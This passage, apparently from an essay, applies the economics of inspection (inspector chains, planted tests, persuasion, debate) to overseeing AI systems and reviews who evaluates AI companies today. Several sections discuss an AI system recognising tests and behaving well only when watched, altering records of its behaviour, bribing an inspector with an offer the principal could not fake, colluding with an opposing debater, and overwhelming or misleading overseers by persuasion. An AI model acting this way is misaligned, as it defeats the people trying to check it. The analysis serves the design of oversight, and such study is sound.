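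*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) shows that a circle of inspectors who check one another can fail even if nobody colludes. Suppose two engineers examine related parts of a program and earn a bonus when their reports agree. If one of them guesses, careful work no longer makes the other's report more likely to match hers, so he may as well guess too.

### A chain with no end

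Strulovici replaces the circle with a chain in which every inspector faces a new inspector. The factory's first inspector can investigate at a cost or do nothing. If the factory has polluted, an investigation finds proof with some fixed probability. The inspector then either accuses the factory or reports finding nothing, which ends the matter. After an accusation, a second inspector can investigate whether the first had proof. If the second accuses the first of inventing the charge, a third can investigate the second, and so on.

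Each accusation earns the accuser a reward and costs the accused a penalty. An inspector who discovers that the previous one had no proof can therefore sell its silence. To rule this out, the principal has to set

reward ≥ penalty the accused would escape + (chance of a false accusation by the next inspector × penalty for it).

For example, suppose the penalty for a false accusation is 10 for the first inspector and 12 for the second, and the third inspector has a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest second one. The second inspector then needs a reward of at least 10 + 0.05 × 12 = 10.6.

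Strulovici proves that if inspectors are purely selfish and investigations sometimes fail, no chain with capped rewards can produce truthful investigations without collusion. To see why, suppose an investigation costs 1 and succeeds 80 percent of the time, and rewards are capped at 10. Penalties cannot exceed 10 either, because the next inspector's reward has to cover them.

An inspector can save the investigation cost of 1 by inventing an accusation, at the risk of a penalty of 10. To deter this, the next inspector must genuinely investigate at least one time in ten, or the added risk of the penalty won't outweigh the saving. But one genuine investigation in five fails, so a liar has at least a 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent chance of escaping, even if the next inspector accuses him every time they don't investigate.

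The liar always collects the reward but pays the penalty at most 98 percent of the time, so the penalty must be at least 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times the reward. The next inspector's reward must be at least as large as that penalty, or the liar could bribe that inspector to stay silent. Each reward is therefore about 2 percent larger than the last, and a reward of 5 passes the limit of 10 after 35 rounds. Raising the limit to 100 slows the growth to about 0.2 percent a round but doesn't stop it.

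Once the principal can't pay enough to keep one inspector truthful, the inspector before that one can lie without fear and has no reason to investigate. The same is true of every earlier inspector, back to the first.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a chain reaches its 35th round only after dozens of accusations in a row. The collapse depends on everyone reasoning backward from that remote event. Abbink's players kept trading favours even though they knew when their game would end, so real inspectors may not reason that far.

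The result also depends on the rules of the chain. Strulovici sketches a version in which the next inspector can also investigate a previous inspector who reported finding nothing. If the chances of exposing an invented accusation and of exposing a concealed finding add up to less than 1, rewards and penalties must still grow without limit. If both chances are 0.8, the sum is 1.6, and this argument no longer rules out an honest chain.

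Strulovici (2016) points out in an earlier outline, *Can rules and institutions be sustained by self-interested agents?*, that inspectors have less reason to recheck a factory after each clean report. Suppose one factory in ten pollutes, and an investigation costs 1 and catches 80 percent of polluters. The first inspector needs a reward of 12.5 for finding proof to make the work worthwhile. After one honest clean report, only about 2 percent of the factories reported clean are polluters, so a second inspector needs 57.5, and a third needs 282.5 after two such reports.

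### When the evidence runs out

Selfish inspectors can fail even without bribes. In *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, Strulovici (2020) studies "information attrition", in which evidence is used up or lost as an inquiry goes on. His main example is a doping test with two blood samples. If the first suggests that the athlete took a banned substance, another laboratory tests the second.

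After the second test there is no blood left, so nobody can check the second laboratory's result. If that laboratory doesn't care about the truth, it will give whichever answer pays better, or skip the test if both pay the same. Its report then doesn't depend on the blood. Rewards based on comparing the two reports therefore can't encourage the first laboratory to be honest, so it has no reason to run its test either.

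A thousand samples would not help, because if the laboratories kept testing, they would eventually reach the last one. The incentive to be honest would disappear for that sample, then for the one before it, and so on back to the first. Strulovici proves that this happens whatever rewards and penalties the principal chooses, provided that the laboratories report one after another and no outside event reveals the truth. The samples never run out, because no laboratory tests even the first one. People who distrust the laboratories can read the same results and reasonably keep disagreeing about the athlete.

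Reproducible evidence avoids the problem. Any number of people can check a mathematical proof, and physicists can measure an electron's mass repeatedly. Strulovici shows that a principal can then keep selfish inspectors honest by rewarding them when later findings support their reports and penalising them otherwise, with amounts that depend on how surprising each report was. In some cases this also works when inspectors use up evidence, as long as the chance of finding more stays the same however much they have used.

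The factory's discharge falls in between, because the waste soon washes away but dead fish downstream can expose a false report without another inspector. Sending all the inspectors at once would also avoid a last report that nobody can contradict, but somebody would still have to collect the reports honestly.

### Planted violations

A principal can also test an inspector with a violation she has arranged herself. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, published in 2012) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who employs Bob to count the till every night. If she pays him a bonus for finding money missing, he will report a shortfall without counting, and he can also skip the counting if she pays him a fixed wage.

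Ann's solution is to occasionally take money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a shortfall, and on other nights only if he reports none. Suppose counting costs Bob 1 and Ann takes money one night in ten. She can pay him 10 for finding the shortfall and about 1.11 for correctly reporting that nothing is missing. If he counts, he earns an average of 2 a night, or 1 after the cost of counting. If he always gives the same answer without counting, he also earns 1 on average, so slightly higher pay is enough to make him count. If Ann took money only one night in a hundred, she would have to pay him 100 for finding the shortfall.

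Rahman lists many real tests of this kind. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes pictures of bombs on the screens of airport baggage inspectors. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

The scheme works only while the inspector can't tell a planted violation from a real one. Suppose a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann has taken nothing. Under her rules, Bob loses his pay if he reports this shortfall, and he reports it only because he thinks Ann may have taken the money. If the waiter confesses to him, Bob earns more by covering up the theft, even without a bribe.

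In Rahman's main model, the principal tests the monitor by occasionally telling the worker in secret to shirk. She pays the monitor only if his report matches her instruction. The worker therefore knows about the test. In the factory example, the principal might order the factory to release a harmless dye on one day in ten. The factory could tell the inspector which days those were. The inspector would then pass every test without leaving the office, and the factory could discharge real waste on the other days.

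Rahman calls the failure to prevent collusion a "notable weakness" of his contracts. He can adjust the payments so that the worker gains nothing by giving the secret away, but he can't stop the monitor from buying it. He adds that a second worker would make collusion-proof contracts possible.

The principal can keep a test secret from the inspectee by using her own testers, but her staff may still leak it. Managers at San Francisco airport's security checkpoints received warnings when undercover inspectors were coming, according to the Associated Press' *Report supports charge that airport screeners were alerted to covert testers* (2006). Defense Daily reported that, in another case, TSA officials emailed their field staff about undercover tests, disclosing the method and describing a tester. A test also achieves little if nobody acts on the result. CBS News' *A security warning, buried*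 reports that five months after receiving a classified audit based on undercover tests, the TSA had not responded to it.

Even a secret test mainly checks whether an inspector is paying attention. A bribed baggage inspector could report every suspicious bag except the one with a red strap that the smuggler had described to him, and still pass every test. To catch him, the principal has to test him with fake bribe offers as well as fake bombs. Police forces have similarly set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer them protection for money.

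### Starting from what the principal knows

A chain of inspectors can also end with something the principal observes herself. In Ichihashi and colleagues' model, a lead engineer might understand one part of a large program and employ other engineers to examine parts that are less and less familiar to her. Neighbouring parts are usually in the same condition, so she can judge the first engineer's report against her own knowledge, the second's against the first's, and so on. No engineer's pay depends on a colleague whose part is further from the lead engineer's expertise, so they can't form a circle in which each shirks because the next one does.

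Suppose each part is either sound or faulty, neighbouring parts are alike 90 percent of the time, and careful work costs an engineer 1. A guess matches the neighbour's report half the time, so careful work raises the chance of a match by 0.4. A bonus of 2.5 for matching is just enough to make careful work worthwhile, and it costs the principal 2.25 on average. If the principal instead judged the tenth engineer directly against her own part, the two parts would be alike only about 55 percent of the time, and she would have to pay more than 10 on average.

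Ichihashi and colleagues find that this chain is the cheapest way to give every engineer a reason to work without relying on their optimism about the others. But it tempts the principal to keep everyone close to what she already understands, where work is easy to check, and to leave less familiar parts of the project unexplored.

Ichihashi and colleagues leave collusion out of their model, but it would be a serious problem. The second engineer could pay the first to see her answer and copy it. He would then earn 2.5 every time without working, instead of 2.25 minus the cost of 1 for working. If the others did the same, the principal would receive ten copies of the first engineer's answer. Ichihashi and colleagues suggest that the principal might discourage engineers from copying each other for free by penalising reports that agree too closely. If the engineers can also pay each other, those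 nearer the principal may need rewards large enough to outweigh any bribe from further down, as in Strulovici's chain.

### Finding honest inspectors

Strulovici's model assumes that inspectors are selfish and that everyone knows this. A single inspector with a reputation for honesty can change the outcome. If the second blood laboratory always tells the truth, the principal can hold the first to account for any discrepancy. If the second is honest only with probability p, the rewards and penalties for the first have to be on the order of 1/p. For example, if the chance of honesty is one in ten, they would have to be roughly ten times as large as if honesty were certain.

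A laboratory can keep others honest only if they believe it is honest, whether or not it is. Strulovici suggests that professions should rely more on oaths where evidence is easily lost, which may explain why courts use them and physicists don't.

Hurwicz believed that honest guardians exist but might be rare. Research on who wants to work for the government gives some idea of whether a principal can find them. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2018), Barfort, Harmon and colleagues invited law, economics and political science students in Copenhagen to guess dice rolls for money. The students saw each roll before reporting their guess, so no one could prove that they had lied about any single roll. But a student who claimed to be right nearly every time was almost certainly cheating.

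Between 14 and 17 percent of the students hardly cheated, while 17 to 23 percent cheated almost every time. Those who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the rest. In India, however, *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that students who cheated on a similar task were more likely to want government jobs. Cheating on the task also predicted corrupt behaviour by civil servants. Selecting the ablest applicants would not have produced more honest recruits on average.

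The Danish results also raise a problem for Becker and Stigler's case for high wages. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between jobs at different hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest students. A wage of 500 might make each inspector more reluctant to take a bribe but also attract people who are more willing to take one. This may not happen in India, where dishonest students already prefer government work.

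The dice game would be an unreliable way for a principal to choose inspectors. A candidate who knew what the game was for could play honestly until he got the job, and even sincere honesty over small sums is weak evidence of how he would respond to an enormous bribe.

### When the inspectee recognises the test

Planted violations are much less useful if the inspectee can identify them. Suppose half of the violations an inspector finds are plants, and the inspector loses a wage of 500 if it hides a plant. Hiding a violation then costs the inspector 250 on average. If the inspectee can tell plants from real violations 98 percent of the time and shares its judgement with the inspector, a violation it calls real is a plant only one time in fifty. The inspector will hide a violation the inspectee calls real for a bribe of little more than 10.

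An AI system that kept track of its own actions might not have to guess. The principal could still plant fake bribe offers, so the inspector would not know whether accepting one would lead to a payment or an arrest. But the system might prove its offer was genuine by including something the principal could not have produced, such as the first stage of a cure for the inspector's daughter.

Corrupt evidence can mislead even honest inspectors. Strulovici recounts how police in Germany, Austria and France found the DNA of a presumed serial killer at 40 crime scenes over fifteen years. The DNA came from a woman who worked in the factory that made their cotton swabs. Other laboratories could have retested the swabs and got the same result. Similarly, if an AI system can alter the records of its own behaviour, successive honest inspectors may confirm a forged record, and a principal who rewards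 agreement will reward them for doing so.

Reproducible evidence is safest when an inspector doesn't have to trust its source, as with a mathematical proof, which is valid or invalid whoever wrote it. An inspector can also test an AI system repeatedly, but a system that recognised inspections could behave well every time, so a hundred trials might be no more informative than one.

A chain that starts from the principal's own observations also fails if the inspectee can tamper with them. At the factory, she could install a sensor downstream where the staff can't reach it. For an AI system, she might measure its computers' electricity use with a meter the system can't access. The reading would be hard to forge, but she would learn only a little from it about what the system was doing, and would still depend on inspectors for the rest.

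## What if the inspector is persuaded rather than paid?

An inspector who refuses every bribe can still file a false report if she believes it. Suppose she finds solvent in the river below the factory, and the manager explains that it comes from a farm upstream. The explanation is false, but it fits everything she has seen, so she reports the factory as clean. A single convincing argument misled her without any bribe, whereas in Kwak's cultural capture an inspector gradually takes on the industry's outlook.

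### What pay can do about an honest mistake

A bribed inspector knows that her report is false. If she earns 500, loses it if caught, and one false report in five is discovered, she expects to lose 100 by lying. A persuaded inspector who is 95 percent sure that the factory is clean sees only a 5 percent chance that her report is false, so she expects to lose 5. Doubling her wage raises this to 10. If she is certain, raising her wage has no effect, because she expects any recheck to confirm her report. A reward for reporting violations also does little, since she doesn't think she has found one.

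Pay can still affect how hard she looks before she makes up her mind. Suppose one such explanation in five is false, and a water sample from between the farm and the factory would expose a false one 60 percent of the time. Taking the sample spares her a false report with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A false report costs her 100 on average, so the sample is worth 12 to her. Once the manager has persuaded her that only one in fifty is false, the sample is worth 1.2 to her. The principal should therefore decide which samples she takes before the manager starts to explain.

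The principal can also make her more cautious by punishing false clearances more heavily than false accusations. If either mistake costs her 100 on average, she clears the factory whenever she thinks it more likely clean than not. If a false accusation costs her only 10, she clears it only when she is at least 91 percent sure it is clean. She then accuses more clean factories, and a manager who can make her 95 percent sure can still get his factory cleared.

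All of this works only if mistakes come to light. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI system instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the AI 67 percent of the time if it was always right and 21 percent if it was always wrong. Without that feedback, they followed it 38 percent of the time if it was always right and 48 percent if it was always wrong.

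In the first experiment, after feedback showed that an AI had just been wrong four times in a row, it still persuaded 61 percent of participants on a fifth question they had been unsure about. An inspector whose errors nobody discovers gets no such feedback, so the same manager might mislead her every year.

### Arguments the regulator cannot follow

Hakenes and Schnabel (2013), in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, study a regulator who gives way to arguments he doesn't understand. They have in mind the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses. Some banks ended up with capital equal to only 2 percent of their assets.

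In the model, half of all banks are good and half are bad, and only the bad ones need stricter rules. A bank looks for arguments by drawing balls from an urn, and each draw costs money. A green ball is an argument for leaving the bank alone, and a red ball is an argument for regulating it. Four fifths of a good bank's balls are green, compared with one fifth of a bad bank's. The bank can put back any ball it doesn't like and draw again, and the regulator sees only the ball it finally shows him. He knows the bank may have redrawn, and he leaves it alone only if he is at least 60 percent sure that it is good.

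Each ball also has a complexity between 0 and 1, and a bank can use only the balls it understands. Suppose banks understand balls with a complexity of up to 0.7. If the regulator accepted any green ball, 94 percent of bad banks would find it worth searching for one, and seeing one would raise his confidence that the bank is good only from 50 to about 52 percent. He therefore accepts only green balls with a complexity above 0.43.

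Complex balls are no better as evidence, but fewer balls now qualify, so the search takes longer, especially for bad banks. A good bank needs about 5 draws on average and a bad bank about 19. Enough bad banks give up that the regulator can be 60 percent sure that a bank showing him an acceptable ball is good, although 66 percent of bad banks still get through.

Now suppose half of the regulators understand arguments only up to a complexity of 0.5. If they cared only about the right decision, they would admit their limit and accept simpler arguments, with complexity between 0.23 and 0.5. That range is as wide as the more capable regulators' range, so the search takes as long, the same banks give up and the decisions are equally good.

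The problem arises when a regulator's future salary depends on how able he seems. An able regulator can always either accept an argument or refute it, so one who does neither reveals that he is less able. The weaker regulator therefore accepts arguments he can't follow. His reputation may suffer if the bank later fails, but good banks sometimes fail too, whereas admitting that he doesn't understand would damage it for certain. Banks respond by presenting flawed arguments in a complicated form, in the hope that he won't notice the flaws.

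With the values in Hakenes and Schnabel's example, their formulas give these results:

| Highest complexity the bank understands | Accepted arguments that the weaker regulator understands | Bad banks the able regulator leaves alone | Bad banks the weaker regulator leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | 66% | 66% |
| 0.7 | 46% | 66% | 95% |
| 0.94 | None | 66% | Over 99% |

More sophisticated banks do harm in this model only when the regulator can't keep up with them and wants to hide it.

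Some of the model's assumptions favor the regulator. He always knows when he doesn't understand an argument, so he could protect himself by admitting it, whereas the inspector who believes the story about the farm thinks she understands it. The model also assumes that simple arguments can carry as much information as complex ones, so a modest regulator loses nothing by insisting on simple ones. Hakenes and Schnabel offer a possible explanation of lenient bank regulation before 2008 but don't test it against others, such as regulators' hope of a job at a bank.

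### Too much to read

An inspector can also be overwhelmed by the number of arguments, even if she could follow each one alone. Suppose she has time to check 40 claims and one of the factory's claims is false. She will check the false claim if the factory submits 40, but she has only a one-in-ten chance of reaching it if the factory submits 400. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in a 2010 article and blamed administrative law for giving companies little reason to limit what they send to regulators.

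Weber (2012), in *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, argues that even regulators who resist every favour are vulnerable to capture, because they depend on the industry for information. The industry in effect works as the regulator's informant, but has interests of its own. Weber's examples include "living wills", the plans that large banks write for an orderly wind-up if they fail. Lawmakers wanted banks to write these plans because they doubted that regulators could impose good ones, but regulators who can't write a plan for a bank may also struggle to judge the one it submits.

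An AI system can produce such a flood in seconds. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 management consultants who used a language model for business analysis. When they challenged its answers, it argued harder instead of reconsidering. Its tactics included large volumes of unrequested data and analysis, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* Stephen Downes, a critic of the study, points out that the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it had none, the model may have been defending a reasonable opinion.

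### How persuasive are AI systems?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that early comparisons of AI and human persuaders gave mixed results. In one of the best known, a 2025 study of 900 people by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 received personal information about the people it was arguing with. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human persuaders in 64.4 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives the result as 81.2 percent higher odds of persuasion, which is equivalent if the odds start out even.

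In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,242 participants. Some took a quiz and were rewarded for correct answers, while others were rewarded for steering a quiz taker towards a right or wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human persuader for some of the quiz takers. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right. Accuracy fell to 55 percent when Claude argued for wrong answers and to 62 percent when humans did. It rose to 82 percent when Claude argued for right answers and to 78 percent when humans did.

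Claude's advantage shrank by about one percentage point with each question. Quiz takers who had seen through one of its false arguments later followed it 61 percent of the time, instead of 73 percent. Those who had seen through a human persuader showed no such drop.

Expert persuaders did no better against newer models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. Coaching from a tool that showed debaters what the AI would have written didn't close the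 gap.

The gap between the AI and the coached debaters did disappear when the researchers limited the AI's replies to roughly human speed and length. Normally it wrote 294-word replies almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Its advantage seems to come from fitting more factual claims into a conversation, about 37 at full speed compared with 12 when slowed.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported similar results from earlier experiments with 76,977 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Telling AI systems to use facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. Personal information about the listener added less than one point, so it may matter less than the result of Salvi and colleagues suggests.

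The claims don't have to be true to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, the instruction to use facts lowered the share of one GPT-4o version's claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent. Telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. But in 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that people who had heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to suspect they had been lied to. Jones and colleagues also found that arguing for the truth gave little advantage. If inspectors respond similarly, a polluting factory can persuade them about as well as a clean one can.

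Most of the effect wears off. In 2025, between 36 and 42 percent of it remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months. But an inspector has to believe the argument only until she files her report, so the fading is less reassuring here than it may be for elections. The principal could make her wait a few weeks and look at the evidence again before signing, though this would slow decisions.

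Researchers have also found large effects on what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. The conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, so a change in someone's stated opinion is a poor guide to whether they will sign. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus they could donate to charity, an AI system raised nearly 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did.

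Outside experiments, people can avoid such conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open attempt at persuasion moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. Four in ten people with the covert chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned the subject. An inspector can't avoid the subject in this way, because her job is to question the inspectee about it.

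### Trained inspectors with the evidence in front of them

Most of these results concern members of the public with weak views and nothing at stake. Some of the experiments tested political opinions, which have no correct answer to check. Quiz questions have correct answers, but the quiz takers had no training in the subject and no documents or measurements to compare with the persuader's claims. The experiments show that AI systems can out-argue skilled people in front of a lay audience, but they are weak evidence of how often an AI system could persuade a chemist to disregard her own test of a water sample.

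Studies of doctors come closer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. All of them could see the image, and the supposed AI gave only a rating, with no argument for it.

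Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave some AI-trained doctors advice that contained errors, which they were free to ignore. According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, the control group's accuracy was 84.9 percent, and that of the doctors who got flawed advice was about 14 percentage points lower. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check, and that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong answers more.

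Doctors, however, expect an AI tool to help them, whereas an inspector knows that the inspectee wants a clean report. Her suspicion should make her harder to mislead, though perhaps by less than one would hope. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that people whose rankings differed most from an AI's thought its advice less correct but moved further towards it. People who considered themselves experts moved less. None of these experiments tested whether an AI system with something to hide could mislead a professional inspector who was free to collect her own evidence, so the size of the danger in that setting is unknown.

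### Listening less

Since much of an AI system's advantage comes from speed and volume, the simplest protection is for the principal to limit the inspectee's word count and require a pause before each reply, though a slowed-down AI system would still argue as well as a champion debater. In the 2025 experiments, conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, so replacing conversation with a short written statement might remove about a third of the effect. But the inspector would then lose the chance to ask follow-up questions, which often expose liars.

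Hakenes and Schnabel note that a regulator might do best to promise never to listen, but that he "cannot close his ears". Once he has heard a convincing argument, he will act on it, so somebody else has to control what reaches him. A colleague who doesn't decide the case could pass on documents and measurements and hold back the commentary, although the inspectee might then try to persuade the colleague.

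How much the principal loses by ignoring explanations depends on how well the guilty can imitate the innocent. Suppose 100 factories have bad water samples, and 40 of them are innocent and have a true explanation that convinces the inspector nine times out of ten. If she listens, she spares 36 innocent factories. She also lets off 6 of the 60 polluters if their false explanations work one time in ten, which seems acceptable, but 54 if they work nine times in ten. If punishing an innocent factory and letting off a polluter do equal harm, listening stops being worthwhile once false explanations succeed more than 60 percent of the time.

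Refusing to listen to anyone punishes all 40 innocent factories and, like extortion, weakens the incentive to stay clean.

The inspector can keep part of the benefit by treating an explanation as a suggestion about where to look. The story about the farm implies that there is solvent in the river above the factory, which she can check by taking a sample. She then bases her decision on the sample rather than on how well the manager told the story. This takes time, and some true explanations can't be tested, perhaps because the evidence has washed away.

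An inspector who decides only on hard evidence can still be persuaded if the inspectee chooses which evidence she sees. The balls in Hakenes and Schnabel's urn are genuine, but a bad bank passes by showing only a green one. If the regulator drew one ball himself, a green one would make him 80 percent sure the bank was good, compared with 60 percent when the bank picks. The inspector should likewise decide when and where to take her samples.

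### Rules that leave nothing to argue about

A principal can go further and fix the decision in advance, which makes arguments pointless, just as it does bribes. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which applies whatever a bank's experts say about its risks and takes much less expertise to check than a risk model. Weber would make banks simple enough for regulators to understand by separating basic services, such as payments and savings, from the rest of finance.

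Such rules are blunt. In *Regulatory complexity and the quest for robust regulation*, Gai, Kemp, Schnabel and colleagues (2019) warn that a simple capital rule may treat safe and risky assets alike, which gives banks a reason to avoid the safe ones. They also think very detailed rules create an illusion of control and encourage banks to look for loopholes. They recommend rules that work tolerably well in many situations, including unforeseen ones, over rules that fit known situations perfectly.

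A fixed rule protects the inspector who applies it from persuasion, but the people who write the rule can still be persuaded. International bank rules began with rigid capital ratios. In the 1990s, as Hakenes and Schnabel recount, the industry argued, with some truth, that these ratios lagged far behind modern risk management, and regulators moved to using the banks' own models. A principal could guard against this by requiring a long delay before any rule change takes effect, but that would also delay changes supported by good arguments.

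### Paying for "I don't understand"

In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, weak regulators do as well as able ones if they can safely admit their limits. A principal could therefore pay an inspector to admit that she doesn't understand a case. Suppose the principal eventually learns the truth, and then pays the inspector 10 if she judged the case correctly and fines her 10 if she didn't. If she instead reports that she doesn't understand, she receives 3. An inspector who would only be guessing expects 0 from a judgement, so she takes the 3. One who is 90 percent sure expects 8, so she gives her opinion. Giving an opinion has the higher expected payoff when she is more than 65 percent sure.

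If the principal pays too much for admitting "I don't understand the argument", no inspector will try to understand it. Suppose working through the argument takes effort worth 4 and makes her 90 percent sure. She then earns 8 − 4 = 4 by working, so she will do the work if the admission pays 3 but not if it pays 5. The payment also has to make up for any harm to her career, unless the principal keeps such admissions out of her personnel file.

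The principal must then decide whether the factory passes when the inspector cannot follow its argument. If it passes, it has an incentive to be incomprehensible. If it fails, it has to find an argument she can follow. In the model, this requirement loses no information, because simple arguments are as informative as complex ones. In reality some true explanations are hard, and the more capable the inspectee, the more of its true explanations may be beyond any human inspector. The principal would have to go without whatever depended on those explanations.

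None of this helps an inspector who wrongly believes that she understands. The principal could find out how often this happens by sending her some deliberately false explanations, much as airport security projects pictures of bombs onto baggage screens. If she learned afterwards which ones had fooled her, she would also get the prompt feedback that Jones and colleagues found people need. But the tests have to be as convincing as the inspectee's own arguments. If no human can write such tests, passing the ones she is given may give her false confidence.

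### An advocate for the other side

Courts give each side a lawyer so that the judge doesn't have to find the flaw in every argument alone. Dewatripont and Tirole's 1999 model, introduced earlier as a way to get evidence for and against a factory, shows how to pay the two sides. Suppose each search for evidence costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The principal punishes the factory if there is evidence only against it, clears it if there is evidence only in its favour, and otherwise postpones the decision. A prosecutor who searches wins when she finds something and the defender doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time, so a reward of 4 for winning just covers her costs. The same is true for the defender.

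When the inspectee is persuasive, the second advocate can also show the inspector what is wrong with an argument before the inspector acts on it. Her pay gives her a reason to look for flaws, while an inspector who is already convinced no longer has a reason to look. But she has the same reason to attack a true explanation, so the inspector will reject some innocent factories' good arguments because of her clever objections. Adding her also gives the inspector twice as much to read.

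The contest has to be fairly even. A human advocate would be at a disadvantage against an AI system that can out-argue world champions, unless the principal also slowed the AI down. The alternative is to use a second AI system as the opponent. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested such debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI systems that had read a story argued for opposite answers to a question about it, before a judge who hadn't read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. AI judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. The judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging because one-sided persuasion gave the truth so little advantage.

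The debaters in that experiment could quote the story, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. This gave the judge some hard evidence, which a debater defending the wrong answer had to explain away. Two advocates arguing about a chemical process or a computer program may have nothing as easy to quote. Debate also protects the inspector only while the advocates want different outcomes. If the inspectee can offer the opposing system something it wants, the two could agree to leave out certain flaws and still debate everything else in front of the inspector.

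## How independent are the inspectors of AI today?

Anyone who inspects advanced AI deals with two inspectees, the company that builds a model and the model itself, and their interests can differ. A company wants a clean public report, but its managers also want to know whether a model their staff rely on is disobeying instructions. The company is therefore the principal when its staff inspect the model and the inspectee when outsiders inspect the company.

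Outside inspectors usually get access to the model through the company. If the model has misled the company's staff, their records will mislead the inspectors too, as the contaminated swabs misled one police laboratory after another.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

A company's own safety staff inspect a new model first and have the fullest access to it, but the company employs them and decides what they may publish. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

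In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessments, and evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a redaction removes the evidence for a conclusion, METR can still publish the conclusion, but readers have to trust it without seeing that evidence.

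Readers already had to take a good deal on trust in METR's earlier reviews. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models could automate AI research, and published its original review and an update. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of the company's internal review, but notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public can't see. In a 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the company's argument depended on, but was unable to publish the answers. A team inside the company can look for evidence itself instead of relying only on what the company provides.

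METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about 71 million dollars in six months. But it does depend on access, because an evaluator that can't see a company's systems has little to report. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The threat of losing access could make an evaluator cautious, just as the threat of losing a fee could.

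Other evaluators take money from the company they evaluate. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) reports that OpenAI also embeds outside evaluators.

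Governments can appoint and pay inspectors without asking the companies. The US has CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also depends on the companies for access to their models. An early draft of a June 2026 executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the version Trump signed asks companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

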